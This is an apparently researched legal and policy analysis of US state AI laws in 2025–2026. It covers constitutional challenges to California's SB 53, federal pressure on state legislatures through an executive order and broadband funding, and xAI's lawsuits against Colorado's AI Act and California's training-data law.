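SB 53 easily passes the discrimination test. Its duties depend on computing power and revenue, wherever a company is based, and they fall heavily on California companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state businesses differently. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that burdensome AI laws could still protect large in-state companies from challengers elsewhere, but this hardly applies to SB 53, which reserves most of its duties for large companies.

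SB 53's geographic reach is more of a problem. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a discussion among appellate lawyers hosted by the investment firm a16z, Paul Mezzina contrasts California's real pork law, which regulated sales in California, with an imaginary one. The imaginary law would forbid farmers in Iowa to raise pigs inhumanely if the pork later reached California, and Mezzina thinks it would still raise serious constitutional questions. SB 53 looks more like the imaginary law because it regulates how developers manage risk, even from models they use only in-house, and treats developers in San Francisco and Seattle the same.

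Another of the lawyers, William Jay, objects to state laws that bar a company from releasing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with the state. He calls this "the camel's nose into the tent". His description is a little unfair to SB 53, which lets a developer post its report on its own website on the day of release.

California has two possible replies to the objection about out-of-state reach. The third lawyer, Allon Kedem, notes that courts may read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only products sold or used in the state, which would avoid the constitutional problem. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for a startup group, suggests that a state may have enough of a connection to out-of-state conduct to regulate it if the conduct has significant effects in the state.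 A cyberattack by an AI model developed in Seattle could have such effects in California.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review defends state AI laws more broadly. In the 1990s and early 2000s, judges struck down some state internet laws because websites couldn't tell where their visitors were. In 2025, the Supreme Court recognized how much the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas law on age checks for pornography sites. The essay argues that AI companies can now also adapt their services state by state. This argument works well for laws about what users see, since a company can switch off a feature for Californians. It is weaker for SB 53, because a safety framework describes how a company handles a model that it offers everywhere.

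The investors' case under the balancing test is also strongest here. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote before Newsom signed SB 53 and were discussing other laws, chiefly New York's bill, but several of their points also apply to SB 53. A developer cannot publish a safety framework for one state only, or keep an openly released model out of California. And because all the leading companies offer free versions of their models, they may have no price to raise to cover compliance costs. The pork farmers did have such options, so Arnold & Porter counts a law among the best remaining candidates for a challenge if a company cannot avoid it by leaving the state or separating its production.

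Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that such laws make anyone safer. They argue that a malicious developer could complete all the required procedures and still offer a harmful product. Judges have sometimes questioned a state's safety claims. Iowa once banned 65-foot trailers that other Midwestern states allowed, so truckers had to go around Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, and Mezzina explains that the justices did not believe the longer trailers were more dangerous.

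Bullock considers the investors' argument "legally dubious". Whether safety protocols are worth their cost is a policy judgment, and in the pork case Justice Gorsuch wrote that such choices usually belong to the people and their representatives. Even *Pike* gives the investors little support. It concerned an Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes that only helped the state's growers, and the Court was careful to distinguish that rule from safety legislation.

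The burden of SB 53 also looks small. Bullock describes the act as requiring the sort of protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. If so, the benefit may be modest too, although the legislature said in findings that AGORA reproduces that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers. Even if the benefit is modest, a burden this small is not "clearly excessive" in relation to it. The trucking case involved physical disruption across a whole region, which is hard to compare with a requirement to publish a document online.

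The divided pork decision makes a challenger's case even harder. Mezzina explains that, under the rule courts use to interpret split decisions, the binding view may be that of the four justices who saw no substantial burden. Under that view, a business that can change its methods does not face a substantial burden.

Some opponents of state AI laws want to get around the pork decision. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI is much more closely tied to interstate commerce and speech than older products were. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, finds in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions a broader constitutional principle under which some state laws violate "the spirit of the Constitution". Frazier says the principle had never been named. A trial judge would probably hesitate to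 be the first to apply it by name.

SB 53 would therefore probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge. The best plaintiff would be a developer outside California that publishes its models openly and does nothing to seek Californian users. A court could rule for that developer without striking down the act for everyone else.

### SB 53 and compelled speech

The First Amendment is a bigger threat to SB 53. When a government makes a company publish information, it compels speech, and the company's chances in court depend heavily on which test the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

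- Under strict scrutiny, the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

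A challenger would want strict scrutiny and could cite recent decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2024 that court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other disputed topics. It also blocked a law requiring companies to report on risks to children, because it made them "opine on" whether children might see harmful content. Other decisions struck down mandatory cancer warnings about chemicals whose dangers scientists disputed. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their own assessments of risks such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon, and experts also disagree about how likely that is.

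California would reply that developers write these documents in their own words and never have to call their models dangerous. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, and a safety framework resembles such a policy. The required report also includes plain facts, such as a model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. The act lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify what they removed, and it does not punish reasonable statements made in good faith.

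The closest ruling so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026, finding that the law probably regulated only commercial speech. He reasoned that the information would help people compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed, and a July brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) urged the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*.

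Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. By that standard, the published summaries of catastrophic risk are the part of SB 53 most open to legal challenge, because deciding whether a risk is catastrophic takes judgment. A company that challenged them would have a reasonable chance of winning, but the rest of the act would probably stand because the legislature made its provisions severable.

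The federal government can also override parts of SB 53 without a lawsuit, because the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer.

### The law on the day of signing

Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, gave federal officials instructions to carry out "consistent with applicable law". The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the federal government. It also did not exempt companies from state law, so a developer that broke a state law could not use the order as a defense. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025), published a week later, says that the order "does not itself preempt state laws".

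No state law lost force when Trump signed the order. The Colorado AI Act was still due to take effect the following summer, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the signing, on January 1.

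## Federal agencies and state legislatures after the order, January to June 2026

Most federal agencies with assignments under the December 2025 order missed their deadlines. Legislators in several states still dropped or weakened AI bills while they waited for the agencies to act, but 29 states enacted AI laws in the first half of 2026.

### What the agencies delivered

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before its deadline. No other agency met its deadline, Jung reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, makes this criticism despite believing that AI policy belongs with Congress rather than the states.

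| Task | Deadline | Result, as last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce: publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Missed; still unpublished on June 22 |
| Commerce: announce the AI condition on leftover BEAD money | March 11 | Missed; "no final decision" on June 30, and no guidance on uses beyond construction by September 30 |
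| FTC: issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11 | Missed; proposed statement on July 1, open to comment until July 31 |
| FCC: open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Clock not yet running on June 22 |
| All agencies: review discretionary grants | None | No sign by mid-June of money withheld over an AI law |
| White House advisers: draft a bill for Congress | None | Four-page list of priorities in March |

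The missing list from Commerce delayed much of the rest. A few days before it was due, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that the list would guide the task force and determine which states lost broadband money. The FCC was also waiting for it, although Carr had said in December that the commission would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. That month, 23 attorneys general, including those of Utah and Tennessee, wrote to the FCC to oppose preemption of state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025).

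In February two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce to include three laws on its list: the Colorado AI Act, the RAISE Act and a New York City ordinance on hiring software. They criticized the RAISE Act for requiring annual audits (Evans, 2026), but the act as amended in March does not require them. Colorado replaced its own act in May, so a list published on time would have been out of date on both state laws within three months.

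One charitable explanation for the delays, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), is that agencies had little time to devise novel policies that could survive in court. An FTC spokesman told Axios in April that the commission's statement would come out "very soon". The commission issued a proposed version on July 1, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* (2026).

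In its announcement, the FTC argued that a company could be deceiving consumers by distorting its AI's outputs to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives", because people expect these systems to be accurate. It named the Colorado AI Act as a law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs, and argued that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law where the two conflict. By then Colorado had replaced the act. The word "undisclosed" also weakens the argument for preemption, because a company could avoid the conflict by disclosing its adjustments.

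### The broadband money

The Commerce Department runs the BEAD program through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In June a House subcommittee asked NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, whether states with AI laws would lose their leftover BEAD money. Roth spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but said the agency had made "no final decision", as Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

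Meanwhile, about $20 billion remained unused. Every state was waiting for its share, including those with no AI law that anyone had called onerous, so the delay gave states little reason to drop AI bills. The delay also annoyed Republicans. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska and two Republican colleagues had written to the agency in March asking for another round of construction grants.

On September 3, NTIA agreed to that round for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of the month, Keith reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

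Some suspected that the administration was already punishing states it disliked. By the June hearing, NTIA had approved the main construction plans of every state except California and Illinois. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, pointed out that these were two of the "bluest" states in the country. Roth denied that anyone had told the agency to slow California down. AI laws are a poor explanation for the delays, because Colorado and New York, whose laws Evans and Langworthy wanted on the list, already had their approvals.

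California's grant eventually came with demands about state law. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that accepting the $1.42 billion would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money that fall but disputed the conditions. According to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the state still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality, which make internet providers treat all traffic alike, and on "carriers of last resort", the phone companies that must serve anyone in their area who asks. The dispute was not about AI, but it makes the threat to attach an AI condition seem more credible.

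### White House pressure on state bills

While the agencies worked on their assignments, the White House contacted state legislators directly, mostly in Republican states. Axios called the result an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy. The White House needed no legal authority to tell legislators that it opposed a bill.

Utah legislators were considering a bill modeled on the California and New York laws, which require large developers to write and publish plans for preventing a catastrophe. The White House sent them a one-sentence memo declaring that it was "categorically opposed", and progress on the bill stalled, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, an Associated Press survey of the states (Levy, 2026). The memo gave the sponsors no legal argument or proposed amendment to negotiate over.

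The White House probably stopped or at least slowed the Utah bill, but the bill might have failed anyway. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), only a handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026, and by July only Illinois was about to enact one. A Utah legislator could also reasonably have thought that a local version would add little, since California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

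Tennessee provides better evidence that the pressure worked, because a bill's sponsor changed position within weeks. Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had written SB 2171 to regulate both frontier models and companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up an ongoing relationship with the user. On March 24, Yager told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children. Two weeks later, Yager supported an amendment that removed the frontier model rules. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention. But Yager's stories to the committee were about families harmed by chatbots, and the amendment left the chatbot rules unchanged, so dropping the frontier rules may have been a small concession.

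Missouri legislators were considering a broad bill on who is liable when AI causes harm, and opponents warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband funding. That is about twice what Missouri would get if the leftover $21 billion were split evenly among the 50 states. MultiState presents the episode as an example of the administration's financial leverage, but Commerce had not listed any state law as onerous or announced the condition that would have put the money at risk.

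The bill could have failed without the broadband threat. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that many states introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had passed one by the middle of the year. Such bills tend to attract wide opposition because they threaten every business that uses AI as well as the few that build it. The prospect of losing $900 million gave the bill's opponents in Missouri an easy public argument, but similar bills failed in states where less money was at stake.

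In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, who had criticized the moratorium in 2025, was the main supporter of an AI "Bill of Rights." The bill would have let parents control their children's access to companion chatbots and required companies to tell consumers when they were talking to an AI. The state House refused to advance it. Speaker Daniel Perez said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge of AI regulation, and DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting.

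The White House put political pressure on Republican allies in several states, including Florida, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). But these provisions, as the Associated Press described them, were of a kind that the White House accepted in other Republican states. Perez went further than the order did, since even the federal law it proposed would have left state child safety rules in place. He may also have found the president's position convenient if he already wanted to stop the governor's bill.

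The broadband threat seems to have mattered most in Virginia, where Democrats controlled the legislature and were unlikely to defer to Trump. MultiState reported that the threat influenced lawmakers' decision to hold back on AI legislation there, and Pluribus News (2026) concluded that fear of losing the money had killed some bills, "largely in Virginia". When Virginia's legislators held back, Commerce had not yet written the funding condition, and the states had good grounds to challenge it in court.

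### What the White House tolerated

The White House fought state rules on how developers manage the risks of frontier models but mostly left chatbot laws alone. In Nebraska, for example, a frontier bill ran into trouble after federal pressure, but the state enacted a chatbot law and restrictions on AI-enabled dynamic pricing, in which software adjusts what customers pay.

Legislators and lawyers often treated the order itself as the source of this tolerance. Alston & Bird described it as making exceptions for state laws on children's safety, data center construction and government procurement of AI, but those exceptions applied only to the proposed federal bill. The White House later went further, telling the Associated Press that it would not target state laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. That promise is hard to reconcile with the order's attack on the Colorado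 AI Act, which was meant to protect people applying for jobs and loans.

Presenting a bill as child protection did not help either. Yager had described the whole Tennessee bill that way, including its rules for frontier models, but those rules were still removed.

States passed many laws of the tolerated kind. In 2025 only California and New York had enacted laws on companion chatbots. By July 2026 another 14 states had passed them, six under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Republican versions more often included strict age checks and parental supervision. Connecticut barred companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless operators programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gave parents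 tools to manage their child's use.

Data centers were another permitted subject, and states enacted 28 laws on them in the first half of the year. Oklahoma, for example, required electric companies to set rates that make large users such as data centers cover the costs they create. Babwah Brennen thinks that chatbots and data centers would have attracted legislators' attention even without the order, though the exceptions may have reassured legislators who were already interested.

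### The states that went ahead

The Illinois legislature ignored the warning and passed a frontier model bill. The bill followed the California and New York laws and added a requirement they lacked, a yearly independent audit of whether a developer complies with its own safety policies. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill drew nearly unanimous support, so most of the state's Republican legislators must have voted for it even though the White House opposed such laws.

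Connecticut took a smaller step on frontier models by protecting whistleblowers at the companies that develop them, without requiring those companies to assess risks or report incidents. It also made employers tell workers and job applicants when they are interacting with an AI system used for employment. Utah's frontier bill stalled the same year, but Utah, Connecticut and Washington all required AI developers to embed data in digital content so that people can tell whether AI created or altered it.

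States also enacted at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. Few of these subjects divided the parties neatly, and legislators in each party passed similar laws, but they did not often work together on them. Of the new AI laws, 31% had sponsors from both parties, compared with 32% in 2025.

The totals come from Babwah Brennen's center.

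| | By July 1, 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws enacted | 121 | 109 |
| States enacting them | 39 | 29 |
| Average per enacting state | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The number of laws fell by a tenth and the number of states enacting them by a quarter. Ten of the 21 states that had not acted were still in session, so the gap could shrink. Legislators had also introduced more AI bills than in 2025, including Republican ones, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy group.

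### How much the threat achieved

Babwah Brennen found no clear pattern of the states most exposed to the order passing fewer laws, as would be expected if it had frightened legislators in general. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The broadband figures are similarly inconclusive about whether states with more to lose were more cautious. States that had enacted AI laws by July had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, compared with $921 million for the other states. California accounts for the gap. It had not yet enacted an AI law when Babwah Brennen made the comparison, but it adopted AI laws later in the year. Counting it among the states with AI laws would reverse the result, with an average of $874 million for those states and $780 million for the others.

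These comparisons count every AI law equally, which hides the effect the White House most wanted. A state that dropped a frontier bill and passed a chatbot law still appears in the table as having regulated AI. MultiState points out that most state AI laws are not very substantive, and that many only set up a study committee or offer guidance to schools. Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork* seems right to conclude that the federal campaign probably changed the kinds of bills that passed but did little to reduce their number.

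Some of that change had begun before Trump signed the order. Governors had already vetoed or otherwise blocked broad AI bills, including some that would have held developers responsible for bias, because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry. Colorado's Democratic governor had wanted to weaken his state's law since he signed it. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, but federal pressure was only one of several causes.

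The White House's clearest gain was therefore keeping frontier model rules out of Republican states. This mattered more politically than it did for the companies. The leading developers still had to comply with SB 53, and one or two similar laws would have changed little about how they work. But a frontier law in Utah or Tennessee would have made it harder to present such rules as something blue states were imposing on everyone else, and would have given that state's members of Congress a reason to oppose a federal ban.

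In Virginia and Missouri, the unfinished rules may have been more useful to the White House than finished ones. If a funding condition had been published, most states would have known they were safe, and the rest would have had something specific to challenge in court. Without one, legislators could not rule out that a bill would cost their state hundreds of millions of dollars, and judges had no decision to review. But this kind of threat weakens each time a state ignores it and keeps its money. By mid-June, the White House had not indicated to the Associated Press that it had withheld funds from any state over an AI law, and only Colorado had faced the Justice Department in court.

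## The lawsuits against state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI sued to block three state AI laws: California's on training data, Colorado's on discrimination, and Minnesota's on software that makes people in photographs appear nude. The Justice Department joined the Colorado suit and filed a statement in the Minnesota one. By mid-November 2026, no judge in these cases had ruled any of the three laws unconstitutional. xAI had the most success in Colorado, where the attorney general agreed to stop enforcement before any judge had considered the merits.

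### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls it the broadest measure any state had passed on how businesses use AI to make decisions about people. The act covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education.

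If a landlord bought software that scores rental applications, the software company was a "developer" under the act and the landlord was a "deployer". Both had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. That term covered unlawful differential treatment, such as marking people down for their race, and unlawful disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking system produces worse results for one group.

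*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) lists the more specific duties. The software company had to disclose how it trained the system and what risks of discrimination the system's intended uses might create. The landlord had to run a risk management program, carry out impact assessments, and tell applicants when the system was involved in a decision about them. That last duty mattered because a rejected applicant who doesn't know software was involved can hardly challenge it under ordinary discrimination law.

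Governor Polis signed the act with "reservations", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). In May 2025 he and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would have to enforce the act, signed a letter about it, the local outlet Rocky Mountain Voice reported. Both men had warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. Legislators could not agree on how to change the act, so they postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

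### xAI's four claims

xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the new date. The complaint contains six counts under four parts of the Constitution.

The first claim is about speech. xAI argued that the act would force developers to give up "objective truth-seeking" and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It also claimed that the act burdened users' right to receive information. xAI relied partly on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The comparison to a web designer is easier to accept for a chatbot's answer about history than for a number that ranks tenants, and the act dealt mainly with outputs like the tenant ranking. The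 act's disclosure duties were a more natural target for a speech claim because they plainly required companies to say something.

JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports that xAI challenged the act under the Commerce Clause because it applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. xAI is a Nevada company with headquarters in Palo Alto and no offices in Colorado. After the pork decision, an effect on out-of-state companies is not enough to invalidate a law, and a decision about whether a Coloradan gets an apartment in Denver has an obvious connection to the state. The claim would be stronger if a Colorado resident applied for a job in Texas and a Texas employer's software scored the applicant there.

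The vagueness claim rests on the Due Process Clause, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids. Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date* reports that xAI called several key terms undefined, including "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", and complained that the act left them for the attorney general to define in future rules. It is odd for xAI to call "algorithmic discrimination" undefined, since its equal protection claim attacks the act's definition of that term, but the complaint about "historical discrimination" is fairer.

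That equal protection claim concerned the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted a company's use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was forbidding discrimination in general while permitting the kinds it approved of, and the Justice Department took up this claim.

### The Justice Department's case

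The department moved to join the suit on April 24. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado did not oppose the motion, and the judge granted it the same day.

The department's complaint argued only that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. It did not rely on preemption or the Commerce Clause, the two specific grounds that Trump's December order had suggested. Cooper and colleagues noted that the complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, and that the department's announcement did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force.

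Court procedure may partly explain this choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as having general public importance. The judge cited that right when he let the department join. A preemption claim carried no such right, and the department would also have had to name a federal law that displaced Colorado's. xAI had already raised a Commerce Clause claim, so the court could still consider it.

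The choice also limited what the department could win. A ruling that Colorado's act discriminated by race would not help the department challenge SB 53 or a law on companion chatbots, because neither regulates discrimination. Nor would it support the administration's broader claim that a patchwork of state laws is unconstitutional.

The first of the department's two arguments was that the act "compels discrimination". Suppose the landlord's software recommends 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants. The landlord has to watch for such gaps and reduce the risk of unlawful ones. The easiest way is to raise Black applicants' scores until the rates match, which means treating individuals differently because of their race. The department predicted in its complaint that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

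The second argument was that the act "authorizes discrimination" through its diversity exemption. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, made both arguments more bluntly when the Justice Department (2026) announced the intervention. She said Colorado was coercing companies into making products that advance "a radical, far left worldview".

### The reply to the equal protection argument

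Weiser's spokesman said the office would "do our talking in our court papers", the Miami Herald (2026) reported, but by mid-November Colorado had not answered either complaint or filed any other papers on the merits. The state had many arguments it could have made.

Its best reply to the first argument is that the act required reasonable care, not equal outcomes, so a gap in results was not enough to violate it. The landlord could check whether the software relied on something that had little to do with paying rent and remove it for everyone, which would narrow the gap without anyone looking at an applicant's race. The department anticipated this reply and objected that companies would have to act on a mere risk, "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". But most legal duties apply before a court has ruled, including an employer's duty not to discriminate.

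The department's argument would also apply well beyond AI. Federal law has allowed disparate-impact claims about hiring since 1971, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that people can bring them about housing. If Colorado's act was unconstitutional because fear of liability might lead companies to adjust for race, those federal rules would be in doubt too. The department's concern had some basis, however, because the Court warned in the same 2015 decision that liability based on statistics alone could push companies toward quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. A cautious landlord, for example, might find it easier to adjust the scores than to work out why they differ.

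The exemption was harder to defend, because Colorado had written "diversity" into the statute as a permitted purpose. The state could point out that the exemption covered only systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool, as when a company advertises an apartment more widely, and not systems that choose among the people in the pool. It could add that the Equal Protection Clause binds governments and not private companies, and that conduct exempt from one statute can still be illegal under others. The department could answer that software that shows an advertisement to one race and hides it from another also excludes people, and that a state classifies people by race when it excuses this for some groups and punishes it for others. A judge who agreed might have struck down only the exemption, which would have made Colorado's law slightly stricter.

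### The agreed halt to enforcement

xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to put the case on hold, pointing out that legislators might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is only a page or so long, but its terms favor xAI considerably:

- Weiser may not start an enforcement action, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues.
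- The same protection covers any law that replaced or amended the act in the 2026 session.
- xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the act or its replacement.

Weiser therefore can't later pursue a company for what it did during the halt. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but other companies appear to benefit too, because the order's wording isn't limited to xAI.

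Rocky Mountain Voice described Weiser as "a defendant who stopped defending". That is a little harsh, since his answer was not due until June 12 and the order suspended all deadlines, including that one. He lost little by giving up enforcement of an act that legislators were about to rewrite. He conceded more by extending the halt to a replacement that nobody had yet introduced.

### SB 26-189

The act never took effect. Colorado repealed it on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which gives companies until January 1, 2027, to comply, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

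The bill was based on a framework that Polis released in March. Legislators were still negotiating the details in late April, so the comparison below shows the replacement's design but not every term of the final statute.

| | Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Replacement, as the March framework set it out |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Transparency notices |
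| Internal checks | Impact assessments and a risk management program | No bias audits or detailed mitigation plans |
| Responsibility for discriminatory results | Developer and deployer each owe reasonable care | Developer liable if the deployer used the tool as designed; deployer liable if it altered the tool or used it in a way the developer did not intend |
| Effective date | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 (as enacted in SB 26-189) |

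The old approach would have required our landlord to look for discrimination before renting to anyone. Under the new one, the landlord would mainly have to tell applicants about the software, and discrimination law would address any harm afterward. This is cheaper for companies, and it settles who pays when a vendor's product discriminates, which the old act left fairly open. But an applicant who learns that software scored the application still can't see how it scored everyone else, so the notice doesn't reveal a pattern of discrimination, and the landlord no longer has to look for one.

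The framework would also have been harder for the Justice Department to challenge. State Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 act, expected the rewrite to assign liability under Colorado's existing civil rights law. The department would then be challenging ordinary discrimination law, and its case would have very little to do with AI.

### Did the lawsuit cause the repeal?

The lawsuit probably did not cause the repeal. Polis and the technology industry already wanted to change the act, and the March framework came out before xAI sued. The governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the framework. When the Justice Department joined the case, the Miami Herald reported that people expected a bill within days. Four days later, Titone predicted legislators would pass a rewrite before the act took effect and said waiting until the end of the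 session was "par for the course" in Colorado.

Some evidence points the other way. Earlier attempts to amend the act had only delayed it, and with two weeks left in the 2026 session no one had introduced a bill. The halt may have weakened the act's defenders, who could no longer count on enforcement beginning on June 30 if talks failed. But it also gave the industry less reason to hurry, because companies no longer faced penalties on that date. It's hard to tell which effect was larger. The administration's earlier attacks on the act may have mattered too, though Polis needed no persuading.

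The lawsuit had a clearer effect on the replacement law, SB 26-189. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser's office would hold a hearing on its proposed rules on October 26 and that enforcement was still suspended. As of November 16, the docket contained no request from xAI for an injunction. Weiser's office could act on a violation that occurs on January 1 only if the court ruled by December 17, which looks very unlikely. Companies will then have a duty to obey SB 26-189, even though the attorney general has promised not to enforce it. The timetable runs from the state's final rules, so Colorado can shorten the wait for enforcement only by finishing them.

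### California's training data law

xAI had brought its first case several months earlier, against California's AB 2013 and without the Justice Department. The training data summaries that this law requires must cover at least 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the law reaches back to models released since 2022, even if hardly anyone still uses them.

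xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would reveal them, and that California would then be taking its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. It also claimed that the law compelled speech and was too vague. In its request for an injunction, xAI said that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

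Judge Bernal ruled on March 4 that xAI had standing to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. But he refused the injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its three claims.

In its property claim, xAI had not identified its secrets. It argued that small differences between companies' datasets matter a great deal in competition, but did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Bernal complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI could fix this weakness later without making its secrets public, because courts can receive such evidence under seal.

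xAI's speech claim, which Bernal judged under intermediate scrutiny, came closest to succeeding. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out biased datasets, but the language it quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator. Bernal also found it hard to believe xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from a description of its training data. He left open whether the law demanded more disclosure than its purpose required. That is probably xAI's best remaining argument, since a buyer comparing two chatbots may not need answers on all 12 topics.

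xAI argued that the term "dataset" was unclear, but it weakened this vagueness claim by using the term throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

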